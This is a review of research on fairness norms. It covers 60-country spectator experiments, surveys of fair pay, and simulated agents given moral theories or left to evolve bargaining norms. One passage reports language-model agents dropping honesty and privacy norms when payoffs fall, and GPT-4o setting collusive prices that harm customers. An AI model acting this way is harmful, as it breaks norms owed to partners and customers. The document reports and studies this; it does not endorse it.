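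*Fairness Across the World*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026, reports the results of the 6-dollar spectator experiment in 60 countries. The Gallup World Poll ran it in 2018 with about 65,000 people, using representative samples of at least 1,000 per country and more than 3,600 in China. The workers were real and came from the same online pool for every country, so spectators everywhere judged the same kind of stranger. Each spectator saw only one of the three situations: luck, merit, or luck with a cost for moving money.

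The outcome is the Gini coefficient between the two workers, which is 1 if the spectator leaves everything as it is, 0.5 after a partial transfer and 0 after an equal split. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, an article on the 2025 working paper, gives the worldwide averages:

| Situation | Average Gini that spectators left |
|---|---|
| Luck decided | 0.366 |
| Luck decided, and half of any transfer is lost | 0.417 |
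| The more productive worker won | 0.678 |

Changing the cause from luck to performance raised the Gini by 0.31, and adding the cost raised it by 0.05. In 2020, Almås and colleagues had estimated 0.26 for the cause and the same 0.05 for the cost. On either estimate, the source of the inequality mattered to people at least five times as much as the cost of removing it. This is striking because economists have often treated lost output as the main argument against redistribution. The two changes are not equal in size, though, since moving from pure luck to pure performance is the largest possible change in cause, while the cost could have been higher than half. The experiment also leaves out the worry that people will work less if the government taxes them more.

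Countries disagreed most about luck. The 2020 analysis ranks all 60 by the inequality their spectators left, and a few of the positions show how differently the two situations sort them (1 is the most equal):

| Country | Rank when luck decided | Rank when the better worker won |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 |
| Canada | 2 | 42 |
| Egypt | 5 | 23 |
| United States | 28 | 57 |
| Tanzania | 30 | 2 |
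| Germany | 37 | 29 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 1 |
| India | 58 | 36 |
| China | 60 | 58 |

Only about a third of each sample saw each situation, so a difference of a few places in the ranking means little, but the large differences are informative. Canadians nearly always compensated the loser of a lottery but were quite willing to let the better worker keep the money. Indians were among the most accepting of inequality due to luck but ranked in the middle on inequality due to performance. A single "tolerance of inequality" setting for each country would miss both patterns.

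Bertil Tungodden, one of the four economists who ran the study, told Science Norway in *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that he considers meritocracy a Western idea rather than a global one. Huang and Mo titled a 2022 paper *Meritocracy as a WEIRD Phenomenon*. The data broadly support this view. The correlation between a country's share of meritocrats and the logarithm of its income per head is 0.62, and the cause of the inequality made the least difference in India and China. But the pattern doesn't divide Western countries neatly from the rest. In Jordan, Turkey and Egypt, the cause mattered at least as much as in the United States, while Spaniards and Czechs were among those more willing to leave a lottery loser with nothing. Wealth, democracy and individualism also tend to go together, so a correlation across 60 countries can't separate them.

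### How many people hold each view

Nobody saw both the luck and the merit situations, so Almås and colleagues calculate the shares of egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians by combining different people's choices. The egalitarian share is the proportion of people who split the money equally even when one worker did better. The libertarian share is the proportion who accept inequality caused by luck. The meritocrat share is the proportion who accept inequality caused by performance minus the libertarian share.

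Il Sole 24 Ore reports that about 50% of people worldwide are meritocrats, 30% are egalitarians and just under 20% are libertarians. These shares don't fit the Gini figures in the same article. The average Gini after a lottery was 0.366, and since no spectator can leave a Gini above 1, at least 36.6% of spectators left some inequality. If 30% are egalitarians, the other 70% accept inequality from performance. Meritocrats accept that inequality but not inequality from luck, so they can make up at most 33.4% (70 minus 36.6). The newspaper may have used another definition. Until that is clear, modellers should calculate the shares from the spectators' choices instead of making 50% of simulated agents meritocrats.

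The evidence comparing the United States and Norway is stronger, because it also includes an earlier experiment in those two countries alone. The two have about the same share of meritocrats, but the United States has many more libertarians and Norway many more egalitarians. So a simulation that portrayed Americans as believers in merit and Norwegians as believers in equality would misrepresent the share of meritocrats in both countries.

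The evidence on China is less consistent. *Luck or merit?*, AlphaGalileo's press release for the published study, reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck. Il Sole 24 Ore puts the share who accept such gains in China and parts of East Asia at 35–40%. In a separate survey covered by Science Norway, 20% of Chinese adults described themselves as libertarians who don't want the government to redistribute income, a higher share than in the United States. Some of the spread comes from differences in the questions, since leaving 6 dollars with a lottery winner is a much smaller commitment than opposing all redistribution by the state.

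A spectator who leaves the money alone may also think the winner is entitled to it, or may just be reluctant to interfere with strangers' earnings. Such reluctance is a serious possibility, because Telle and Tjøtta tripled the share of Americans who moved nothing just by adding a button. Huang and Mo, with Margot Belguise, later ran an experiment in China and France on whether participants are non-meritocrats or "choice-reluctant meritocrats". Tungodden raises the further difficulty that people in some cultures don't believe in luck and see a purpose behind every event. They may not see a lottery as arbitrary.

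A follow-up study in Norway and Shanghai suggests another motive. Adults decided whether to redistribute rewards between two children, some as young as five. Norwegians accepted almost no inequality from luck, while the Chinese participants accepted nearly as much between five-year-olds as between adults. According to NHH's *Fair or Unfair?*, people in Shanghai agreed more strongly that children should learn that life is not always fair, and those who agreed more strongly allowed more inequality. Some participants may therefore have allowed inequality to teach children this lesson, even if they did not think the result was fair.

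These motives matter when the agents have a role other than spectator. An agent that believes the winner is entitled to the money would vote against a tax on windfalls, while one that merely dislikes interfering might be glad to let the government redistribute it.

### Why 95% of the variation can lie within countries

In *Great Plains, Few Peaks*, Bechert and Osberg (2026) reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They use a 2019 survey in which 51,582 people in 34 countries said what they thought various jobs pay and should pay. They calculate each person's fair pay ratio by dividing what the person thinks the chairman of a large national company should earn by what they think an unskilled factory worker should earn. Only 4.9% of the variation in these ratios is between countries. The rest is among people in the same country, and 86.3% of that comes from the fifth of each population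 that favours the largest gaps.

The ratios at the middle and near the top of the distribution show why:

| Country | Median fair pay ratio | Ratio at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Great Britain | 5.0 | 20.8 |
| Germany | 5.3 | 41.7 |
| United States | 6.3 | 50.0 |
| India | 8.0 | 30.4 |
| Taiwan | 16.7 | 142.9 |

The median American would pay the chairman about six times as much as the worker, and one American in ten would pay at least 50 times as much. The median American chief executive actually earned about 372 times as much as a production worker in 2024. The medians in most countries are close together by comparison. Bechert and Osberg infer that countries share an egalitarian majority and differ mainly in how extreme their inegalitarian minority is. They warn against treating a country's average as its national character.

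The 4.9% depends, however, on how variation is measured. Bechert and Osberg use the square of the coefficient of variation, so an answer far from the average counts for much more than one nearby. Suppose nine people give a ratio of 5 and one gives 105. The average is 15. The nine are each 10 away from it, and their squared distances add up to 900. The tenth is 90 away, which contributes 8,100, or 90% of the total. In the survey, the top 1% of Americans gave ratios of 333 or more, and in Venezuela the top 1% went above 1,700. With answers like these, the share of variation within countries would be very high even if typical opinions differed a good deal between countries. Typical opinions do differ somewhat, as Taiwan's median is eight times Norway's.

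Majorities in two countries can also disagree when only a small share of the variation lies between the countries. In a hypothetical example, two countries are equally large, and every spectator either leaves the lottery winner with everything or splits the money equally. In the first country, 20% of spectators leave the winner with everything, and in the second, 60% do. The average Gini coefficients are 0.2 and 0.6, so the variance between the countries is 0.04. The variance within them averages 0.20, because people in each country disagree. Only a sixth of the total variation lies between the countries, yet a majority would vote to split the money in the first and to leave it all with the winner in the second. Knowing the country therefore helps a great deal in forecasting the vote but only a little in guessing what one citizen thinks.

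The two studies also measure different things. A spectator knows exactly why one worker has more money, but someone judging a chairman's pay has to decide how much of it reflects talent, effort, connections or luck, so the answer mixes a fairness norm with beliefs about the world. In the pay survey, people said what the jobs do pay just before saying what they should pay, which may have anchored their answers to local salaries. The survey's 34 countries include India but not China, and only one is in Africa, so it misses many of the places where the spectators' choices differed most from the Western pattern. Bechert and Osberg say that they cover only one aspect of attitudes to inequality.

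The two findings are compatible. People in most countries think top earners should get far less than they do, though people within the same country disagree about how much less. Countries still differ in the share of people who would take money from someone who was merely lucky.

### Future executives and ordinary Americans

Some of the disagreement within a country follows social position. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2025), 271 MBA students at Cornell University made the spectator's choice in class. The students left a Gini of 0.43 when luck had decided the winner and 0.62 when the better worker had won, compared with about 0.36 and 0.56 for the American public. The gap between the students and the public is roughly a quarter to a third as large as the gap between the United States and Scandinavia.

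The students differed from the public even more in how they responded to the cost of redistribution. When half of any transfer would be lost, the Gini coefficient the students left was 0.20 higher, while the public's choices barely changed. A model that assumed future managers share the public's indifference to cost would wrongly predict how they set pay, and perhaps what they lobby for. Preuss and colleagues found similar results among undergraduate business students at the same university.

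It is less certain how much of this difference is due to class. Only 56% of the MBA students were born in the US, so comparing them with Americans partly compares nationalities. People who choose business school may also differ from others of their class, and about a tenth of the students came from families that had at times struggled to afford necessities. Each student also saw all three situations, while each spectator in the public sample saw only one, and a costly transfer probably looks worse next to a free one. A survey that Preuss and colleagues cite provides better evidence about class. It found that the richest 5% of Americans accepted more inequality than everyone else.

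Norwegian data also support this. In a representative sample of 15-year-olds that Almås and colleagues describe, those from families in the bottom fifth for both income and education held egalitarian views of fairness more often than the rest. The two groups were about equally selfish on average, giving away similar shares when they divided money that they had a stake in themselves.

Experience can change these views. Norwegian ten-year-olds are mostly egalitarian, but most become meritocrats within a couple of school years. An American trial assigned three- and four-year-olds to preschool at random, and more than two years later those who had attended were more egalitarian than those who had not. Adults who have been unemployed are less willing to let others keep their earnings. A simulation that runs over decades may therefore need agents whose norms change with age and experience.

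### Country, group or type of person

If every agent in a simulation of Americans is given the national average, the agents may resemble nobody. Suppose 36% of spectators leave a lottery winner with all 6 dollars and 64% split the money equally, for an average Gini of 0.36. An agent that matched this average would give the winner 4.08 dollars and the loser 1.92, a division no spectator chose. The equal split would easily win a vote among the spectators, but a society of average agents would never choose it.

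Giving each agent a type and letting the country determine how many agents there are of each is more faithful to the data. In the United States and five European countries, Harrs and Sterba found large differences between egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians in their support for taxes and transfers, so the types predict more than behaviour in a game. They also found that believing in merit strongly predicts what meritocrats want from policy but predicts less well what other people want. An agent therefore needs both a fairness view and a belief about how much luck matters. Almås and colleagues found the two uncorrelated across the 60 countries, so a modeller can draw them separately.

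Demographic labels are a poor substitute for types. In the 60-country data, women left a Gini only 0.013 lower than men did, city dwellers left one 0.011 lower than others did, and higher education had no clear effect. These are worldwide averages, so they could hide class effects that run in opposite directions in different countries. Still, knowing that an agent is a 40-year-old urban woman barely helps predict whether she would compensate a lottery loser.

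The three types are too few, since about a third of the Americans in Harrs and Sterba's study and 44% of the MBA students fitted none of them. Many of those students were what Preuss and colleagues call weak meritocrats, who redistribute more after luck than after performance but still leave the lucky worker with more. The spectator's formula can represent them if the fair share for the high earner is, say, 60% after a lottery and 80% after a contest.

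Weighting agent types by country works for taxes and other national questions, where the evidence comes from national samples. For bargaining, gifts and common projects, evidence from small-scale societies supports modelling each community separately and including whatever familiar custom the situation brings to mind. Tanzania includes the Hadza, who share reluctantly, and the Sangu, whose farmers and herders both offered a little over 40%. A national sample of 1,000 Tanzanians would include few or no Hadza, so a modeller simulating a Hadza camp has to start from what anthropologists have recorded there.

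## What changes when simulated agents are given a different moral theory?

Experiments with people show how simulated agents should behave, but not which mechanism should produce that behaviour. An agent may offer 40% of a sum because it values fairness, because it has learned that others expect 40%, or because lower offers have cost it money before. Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, wrote a program for each explanation, plus a mixture, and compared all four with people playing the ultimatum game.

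### Self-interest, values and norms

The self-interested agent learns from the money it earns. It keeps a score for each possible share of the sum, chooses a share with probability proportional to its score, and adds the money it receives to that share's score. For a responder, the chosen share is the largest demand it will accept.

The values agent weighs wealth against fairness. If it gets 600 out of 1,000, its wealth value is 60% satisfied and its fairness value 80%, because satisfaction with fairness falls steadily from 100% at an equal split to zero when one player takes everything. Agents differ in how much more they care about one value than the other. Adding up the two weighted satisfactions would make the best demand either half or everything, a fault that Fehr and Schmidt's formula also has in the dictator game. Mercuur and colleagues therefore used a formula in which a value counts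 more the more it is neglected, which allows demands in between.

The norms agent does what it thinks others expect. As a responder, it rejects any demand above the average of those it has seen. As a proposer, it demands the midpoint between the lowest demand that responders have rejected and the highest they have accepted. In the mixed population, some agents always follow their values and the rest always follow norms.

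The human data came from five experiments with 5,950 demands and replies. Mercuur and colleagues let the agents play until their behaviour settled, then compared it with what people do in their first round:

| Players | Average demand out of 1,000 | Demands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People | 562 | 81% |
| Self-interested agents | 551 | 60% |
| Values agents | 561 | 82% |
| Norms agents | 494 | 50% |

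Only the values agents and mixed populations in which few agents followed norms fell within the 95% interval for people on both measures.

Over ten rounds, people's demands rise slightly, while their acceptance rate dips and then recovers. The values agents never change, so they cannot reproduce this. The norms agents' demands followed the human pattern closely, but their acceptance rate dropped to about half in the second round, because each responder had taken the first demand it saw as its limit and about half of the next demands were above it. Populations with around 10 norms agents out of 32 stayed within the human range in most rounds. Across both tests, the mixture matched people most often, though no mixture reproduced the late recovery in acceptance.

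The close match supports the values agent less than it appears to. The agent's behaviour depends on two adjustable numbers, the average and the spread of the agents' preference for wealth over fairness, and Mercuur and colleagues chose the pair that came closest to the two human averages in the table. With two numbers to adjust and two to match, a good fit is not surprising. They did not fit the spread of demands, which was narrower among the agents (a standard deviation of 104) than among people (129). They suggest measuring people's values separately and putting those measurements into the agents, which would be a much harder test.

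### Moral theories as rewards

All of Mercuur's values agents define fairness as an equal split. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) varied the moral theory and rewarded each reinforcement learning agent according to one of three philosophical traditions. Utilitarianism judges an act by the total good it produces, deontological ethics by whether it respects a duty or rule, and virtue ethics by the character traits it expresses.

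In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. The utilitarian agent's reward is the sum of the two payoffs. One virtue agent values equality, and its reward is 1 minus the gap between the payoffs divided by their sum:

| What happens | Selfish reward | Utilitarian reward | Equality reward |
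|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Agent defects, other cooperates | 4 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Agent cooperates, other defects | 1 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Both defect | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The deontological agent loses 5 points if it defects against a player who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise gets nothing. Another virtue agent values kindness and gains 5 points whenever it cooperates. A mixed virtue agent gives equality and kindness equal weight.

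The agents' behavior mostly follows from the payoffs in the table. A utilitarian agent earns one point more by cooperating, whatever the other player does, so it always cooperates, and a selfish opponent exploits it in every run. An equality agent does best by matching the other player, so it defends itself against a selfish opponent by defecting. But two equality agents have no reason to prefer cooperation to mutual defection, and they ended up defecting in half of the 100 runs. The deontological rule permits defection against a defector, yet the deontological agent also let selfish opponents exploit it, presumably because it could never be penalized for cooperating.

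Changing the game had effects as large as changing the theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish agents never reached mutual cooperation with anyone. In the volunteer's dilemma, where both players do worst if neither acts, they reached it with most of the moral agents in over 40% of runs. In the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation gives each player the highest payoff, the figure was over 55%. A modeller can therefore make a society much more cooperative by changing the payoffs and leaving the agents selfish.

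The effect of a moral theory also depends on the other agents in the population. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) put 16 agents in each population and let them choose their partners. They added four antisocial types, including one that tries to minimize the total payoff. Half of each population belonged to one type, and every other type had one member. When utilitarian or kindness agents were in the majority, about 70% of choices were cooperative by the end. With a deontological majority, the figure was 60%, even though the deontological agents cooperated almost all the time.

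The reason was their choice of partners. A deontological agent is penalized only for defecting against a cooperator, which it can do by accident because agents sometimes act at random. It can avoid this risk by choosing partners who always defect. The deontological agents therefore sought out the most aggressive players, who repeatedly exploited them. As a result, the deontological agents earned less in the game than any other type, though they scored well by their own moral standard. The rule that led two deontological agents to cooperate fully with each other benefited the most aggressive players in a mixed society.

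### Adding a concern for the worst-off

*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) presents RAWL·E, a method named after the philosopher John Rawls that rewards agents for following maximin. Woodgate and colleagues designed it because agents that learn norms by copying a society may also copy its injustices. In the simulation, four agents gather berries on a grid, eat them to stay healthy, and can throw them to one another. An agent's well-being is the number of steps it could survive on its current health and the berries it carries.

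At each step, an agent checks the well-being of whoever is worst off before and after it acts. If the lowest well-being has risen, the agent gains 0.4 points on top of its ordinary reward. In the published algorithm, it loses points if the lowest well-being has fallen, but in the description of the experiments, it loses 0.4 whenever it could have raised the minimum and did something else. The second rule is morally different because it penalises an agent for failing to help, even if it did no harm.

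Each agent also records its habits as if-then rules, and a rule counts as a norm once 90% of the agents share it. Under one norm that emerged, agents throw a berry when their own health is high and a neighbour's well-being is low.

In the capabilities scenario, tall agents can reach only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the allotment scenario, each agent can harvest only its own plot, and some plots grow more than others. Woodgate and colleagues compared RAWL·E agents with a baseline of ordinary learning agents, who also received a reward for throwing berries to others:

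| Average result | Capabilities, baseline | Capabilities, RAWL·E | Allotments, baseline | Allotments, RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of well-being | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Steps survived, out of 50 | 38.1 | 40.5 | 47.4 | 48.2 |

Inequality fell by nearly half and the worst-off agent's well-being rose sharply. But the increase in berries eaten by the agent who ate least was not statistically significant, and the gain in survival was too small to matter much. The survival figures are also hard to reconcile with the published settings, because an agent that starts with 5 units of health and loses 0.01 per step could not starve within 50 steps.

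The maximin bonus may not explain all of the change in behavior. To avoid giving RAWL·E agents more reward overall, Woodgate and colleagues cut the agents' reward for finding or eating a berry from 1 to 0.8, but left the reward for throwing one at 0.5. This made sharing more attractive relative to eating, even without the bonus. A third group of agents with the reduced rewards and no bonus would show how much of the change came from the bonus.

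### Teaching a theory to a language model

A language-model agent has no reward formula that a designer can replace, so the designer has to retrain the model or rely on a prompt. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) first prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, either to be purely self-interested or to balance self-interest with morality. Under both prompts, it cooperated at high rates and its choices depended little on the payoffs. The researchers then fine-tuned the model, training it further on example answers.

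Their moral theory comes from Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could want everyone to follow. As a formula, it is

U = (1 − κ) × (payoff expected from how others actually play) + κ × (payoff if the other player used the same strategy)

The moral agent has κ = 0.5 and the self-interested agent κ = 0. Each learned from 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 81 points, but if only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. If the first mover cooperates, a self-interested second mover defects to gain 9 more points. The moral agent also considers what would happen if every second mover defected. Because it is equally likely to play either role, it would then average 62 points instead of 81, so it cooperates.

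The Kantian rule doesn't always favour cooperation. In one of the six test games, two players who cooperate get 45 each, while a player who exploits a cooperator gets 90 and the cooperator gets 10. If everyone exploited cooperators, each player would average 50. The trained moral agent returned cooperation only 32% of the time in this game, compared with 100% in the other five. The self-interested agent never returned it. The two agents behaved very differently on the game they had trained for, and mostly in line with their theories.

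They did much worse in the ultimatum game, which was not in the training examples. In one version, the responder gets 15 points by accepting and 10 by rejecting. Under both theories, the responder should accept. The moral agent accepted 2% of the time and the self-interested agent never did, compared with 54% for the original model and 81% for people. The self-interested agent gave up points by rejecting the low offer, so it was not self-interested in any ordinary sense, despite what its training examples were meant to teach.

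Lu and colleagues also had the agents set prices as one of two competing sellers. When the prompt stressed competition, the self-interested agent charged the normal competitive price and the moral agent charged less. But a seller following the Kantian formula considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price, so it should lean towards the monopoly price. The moral agent may have learned a general idea of decent behaviour instead of the formula. The untrained GPT-4o, the most consistent cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, set the highest prices when the prompt hinted at collusion. Cooperation between sellers harms their customers, so a high cooperation rate doesn't by itself show that a society is fair.

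Reinforcement learning can also shift a language model's moral judgements. *MoralReason* (2025) used it to raise a model's agreement with utilitarian answers on unfamiliar dilemmas from about 0.21 to 0.96, and with deontological answers from 0.21 to 0.66. Virtue ethics was harder to teach. But the dilemmas were hypothetical, so the model could endorse a principle without giving anything up.

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, tested what agents do when following a norm lowers their payoff. In their simulation, MoralSim, the norm comes from the situation rather than from an assigned moral theory. In one scenario, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them, and either can gain by under-reporting. In the others, companies can profit by misusing customers' data or by selling a polluting cleaner.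 The agents play repeated rounds of a prisoner's dilemma or of the common-pot game that Henrich and colleagues ran with the Orma and Machiguenga.

Across nine models from early 2025 or before, the share of moral choices ranged from 7.9% for Qwen-3 to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Every model cooperated more in the moral setting than in a neutral version of the same games, with GPT-4o rising from 20% to 68%. Every model also cooperated less when a low payoff could eliminate it. Most were more honest with a business partner than careful with customers' privacy. Newer models may behave differently, but these results show that agents may not keep to a norm just because it is written into the scenario. Dropping a norm under pressure may be realistic, since people do it too, but a modeller would have to check that the agents do it about as often as people.

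### Does a better theory make a fairer society?

In the harvesting simulation, the Rawlsian agents were rewarded for raising the lowest well-being, and it rose. This shows that the training worked. It shows that the agents made their society fairer only if we already assume that the position of the worst-off is what makes a society fair, so the result gives no independent support for maximin as a theory of fairness.

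The same circularity appears in Tennant and colleagues' work with pairs of agents. They note that their measure of collective return is identical to the utilitarian agent's cumulative reward, and that their measure of equality is identical to the equality agent's cumulative reward. If each agent had scored highest on its own measure, the experiment would not have shown which theory is better.

The equality agent did worse on equality than the other moral agents. It learned slowly and was still exploiting some of its partners after 10,000 rounds, though it gradually came to cooperate in longer runs. So even a circular measure can show that a reward has failed to produce its intended result. More interestingly, the utilitarian agents achieved more equality than the equality agents without being rewarded for it. That result isn't circular, but it may hold only for games like these, where an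 equal outcome produces the highest total.

A society can also score high on equality when everyone in it is badly off. In the mixed populations, equality was high when most agents were trying to minimise the total payoff, because nearly all of them defected and ended up equally badly off. Among the equality agents, about as much of the equality came from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation. Reporting the total and lowest payoffs alongside equality shows whether the agents are equally well off or equally badly off.

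Sometimes a result is circular because of how the scores are calculated. Backmann and colleagues report that moral framing lowers agents' payoffs, but they score each payoff against the best and worst the agent could have got given its opponent's move, and in both games cooperating always earns less than defecting. The morality and payoff scores therefore add up to roughly 100% for every model, such as 76.3% and 24.4% for GPT-4o-mini, so raising one must lower the other. The morality score also assumes a contested ethical view, that agents should cooperate even with opponents who defect. Half of the fixed opponents always defect, so an agent that cooperates only with cooperators would score around 50%, although many people would call its behaviour fair.

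The right independent measure depends on the question. To test whether agents behave as people do, modellers should compare them with human behaviour that was not used to set the agents' parameters. Mercuur's agents would pass this test if values measured in a survey predicted how the same people bargained.

To judge which theory produces the fairer society, researchers should choose a measure before they see the results, and it should not be part of any agent's reward or follow from it by arithmetic. In the harvesting scenarios, berries eaten and steps survived come closer to meeting these conditions than well-being does, and the results on them were mixed. RAWL·E agents ate more equal numbers of berries, with the Gini coefficient falling from 0.09 to 0.04 in the capabilities scenario and from 0.14 to 0.06 on the allotments. But neither the total eaten nor the smallest number eaten by any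 agent rose significantly, and the gain in survival was negligible. Researchers can also give each theory a real test by scoring its agents on rival theories' measures, which they were not trained on, in several games and among different neighbours.

Every measure of fairness rests on moral assumptions, however. Even the number of berries eaten matters only if we think agents should be fed. Deciding which theory deserves to be chosen therefore depends partly on moral argument. One could ask outside spectators to judge the final distributions without telling them which theory the agents followed. Their verdicts would be independent of the agents' rewards but would reflect the spectators' own norms. The inequality in both harvests begins with luck, in an agent's height or its plot of land. Norwegians and Indians differ sharply over inequality that comes from luck, so panels from the two countries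 might well disagree about whether the baseline society was unfair.

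## Can fairness norms be left to emerge instead of being assigned?

A designer who doesn't want to reward agents for following a particular moral theory can give them no fairness rule. The agents start with a mixture of behaviours, and the successful ones spread through learning, imitation or reproduction. The designer then checks which way of sharing has become common. This method is appealing because an equal split that emerges without a rule seems independent of the designer's own views, though the designer still decides what the agents can gain, whom they meet and what they know about each other.

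### Dividing a cake

The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), starts with two people dividing a chocolate cake to which neither has a special claim. Each demands a share without knowing the other's demand. If the two demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both people get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. In the simplest version, players can be modest and demand a third, be fair and demand half, or be greedy and demand two thirds:

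| Player's payoff | Meets a modest player | Meets a fair player | Meets a greedy player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Greedy | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Players meet at random, and any strategy that earns more than the average becomes more common in the next generation.

If everyone demands half, everyone gets half. A modest newcomer who demands a third would get only a third, and a greedy one who demands more than half would get nothing, so neither can spread. No other single demand is stable, because greedy players can invade a modest population and modest players can invade a greedy one.

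A population of half modest and half greedy players is also stable, however. The modest players get 1/3. The greedy players get 2/3 in half of their encounters and nothing in the rest, which also averages 1/3. If greedy players become more common, they meet each other more often, earn less and decline again. A fair newcomer gets 1/2 from the modest half and nothing from the greedy half, for an average of only 1/4. Players in this population average 1/3 instead of the 1/2 they would get under equal division, because greedy pairs lose the whole cake and modest pairs leave a third of it unclaimed.

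The starting mixture determines which outcome the population reaches. If the three strategies are equally common, modest and fair players average 1/3 and greedy players 2/9. As the greedy players decline, the fair players do better and take over. If the population starts with 40% modest, 10% fair and 50% greedy players, the fair players earn the least and die out. More starting mixtures lead to equal division than to the modest–greedy split, but the split is common too.

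### Who meets whom

Skyrms gets a much stronger result by making players slightly more likely than chance to meet others who use the same strategy. If a strategy makes up a share p of the population, a player using it meets another who uses it with probability p + e(1 − p), where e is the strength of the correlation.

Modest players get 1/3 whatever happens. For greedy players to do equally well, half of their encounters must be with modest players. A rare fair player meets modest players just as often, and also meets other fair players in a fraction e of its encounters. Its average payoff is therefore

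1/2 × (1/2 + e)

which is more than 1/3 whenever e is above 1/6. Beyond that point, even a few fair players can invade the modest–greedy population. This agrees with Skyrms's simulations, in which the modest–greedy outcome virtually disappears at e = 0.2 and nearly every population ends up dividing equally. Skyrms calls this "perhaps, a beginning of an explanation" of where our concept of justice came from.

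D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, ask why players with the same strategy should tend to meet. Relatives might inherit the same strategy and live near one another, but Skyrms wants the model to cover imitation and rational choice as well as genes. Rational players would choose partners for their own benefit, so fair players would look for each other, greedy players would avoid each other, and modest players would have no reason to prefer one partner over another.

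When D'Arms and colleagues simulated a population in which only fair players sought out their own kind, with e = 0.2, the modest–greedy outcome reappeared. A rare fair player meets a fair partner 20% of the time and a modest one 40% of the time, so its average payoff is 0.30, slightly too low for it to spread. Letting greedy players avoid each other to the same degree increased the range of starting mixtures that led to the modest–greedy outcome by about 67%. Reducing players' payoffs for being choosy increased it by roughly another 13%.

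D'Arms and colleagues also propose standards for evolutionary models that leave out psychology and history. Such a model should represent a situation people often faced, give the same result under varied conditions, and work through more than one mechanism, such as genes or imitation. They doubt that people have often faced anything like the cake game, since real divisions rarely have a referee who confiscates the cake, though they allow that food might spoil while people argue over it. Their main complaint is that equal division depends on the details of how players meet, which Skyrms had treated as unimportant.

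In *Reply to critics* (1999), Skyrms defends the equation behind the model as a reasonable description of cultural evolution by imitation. He also argues that the bargaining game applies widely to social exchange and matters at least as much to social contract theory as the prisoner's dilemma does. *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice* answers D'Arms and colleagues with a spatial model of the division game. If players both deal with their neighbours and copy them, they end up surrounded by players like themselves, so the correlation arises without anyone seeking out similar players.

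Which assumption is better depends on the society. Skyrms's assumption suits a village where people learn from those they trade with, and D'Arms and colleagues accept that social learning would produce some correlation. Their own assumption suits a market where strangers choose their partners. How strategies pass from parent to child also matters. *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* adds a genetic basis for the strategies and gets very different results. A modeller who programs the rules for meeting and inheritance may therefore be choosing the norm without realising it.

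### A reputation for refusing low offers

Reputation can have a similar effect. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) gave each player two numbers, the share it offers as proposer and the smallest share it accepts as responder. Players took both roles, and successful ones left more offspring, which inherited the two numbers with small random changes. Both numbers fell almost to zero.

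A simplified version with only two possible offers, say 40% and 10%, shows why. Suppose everyone offers 40% and rejects 10%. A player who offers 40% but would accept 10% does exactly as well as the others, because nobody is making low offers. Such players can become common by chance. Once they have, anyone who offers 10% has the offer accepted and earns more than the rest, so low offers take over.

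Nowak and colleagues then let proposers sometimes find out what a responder had accepted before. Proposers who would normally offer 40% offer less to someone known to accept less, which puts tolerant players at a disadvantage. Even a small reduction in the average offer stops tolerant players from spreading among fair ones. A population of low offerers is still stable in the simplified game, but with some random variation, fair offers replace low ones in the long run. Fair offers also evolve in the full game.

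These players refuse low offers because players who did so in the past earned more, not because they dislike inequality. This explanation is plausible for communities where people hear about each other's bargains. It is less convincing for laboratory games between strangers, unless people bring habits from everyday dealings into the laboratory. In a simulation, the modeller can get nearly selfish or fair bargaining from the same agents by deciding whether past deals become known.

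### When labels start to matter

The agents discussed so far all look alike. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) gives agents visible tags that initially mean nothing. Each agent remembers what recent opponents demanded and usually makes the demand that would do best against those demands.

Suppose the tags are blue and orange, and several blue agents happen to meet orange agents who demand two thirds of the cake. The blue agents' best response to orange agents is then to demand a third. Orange agents learn that blue agents settle for a third, so they keep demanding two thirds. An orange agent who asked for half would get less, and a blue agent who asked for half would get nothing. No agent can do better by changing its demand alone, so the custom can last a long time. Axtell and colleagues emphasise that such expectations may have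 arisen from purely random events and have no prior justification.

Unlike the modest–greedy population, this society wastes no cake, because agents know from the tags what to expect, and the demands of a blue and an orange agent add up to exactly one cake. Orange agents get twice as much as blue ones, but the average payoff is half a cake per agent, the same as under equal division, so a researcher who reported only the average would miss the difference.

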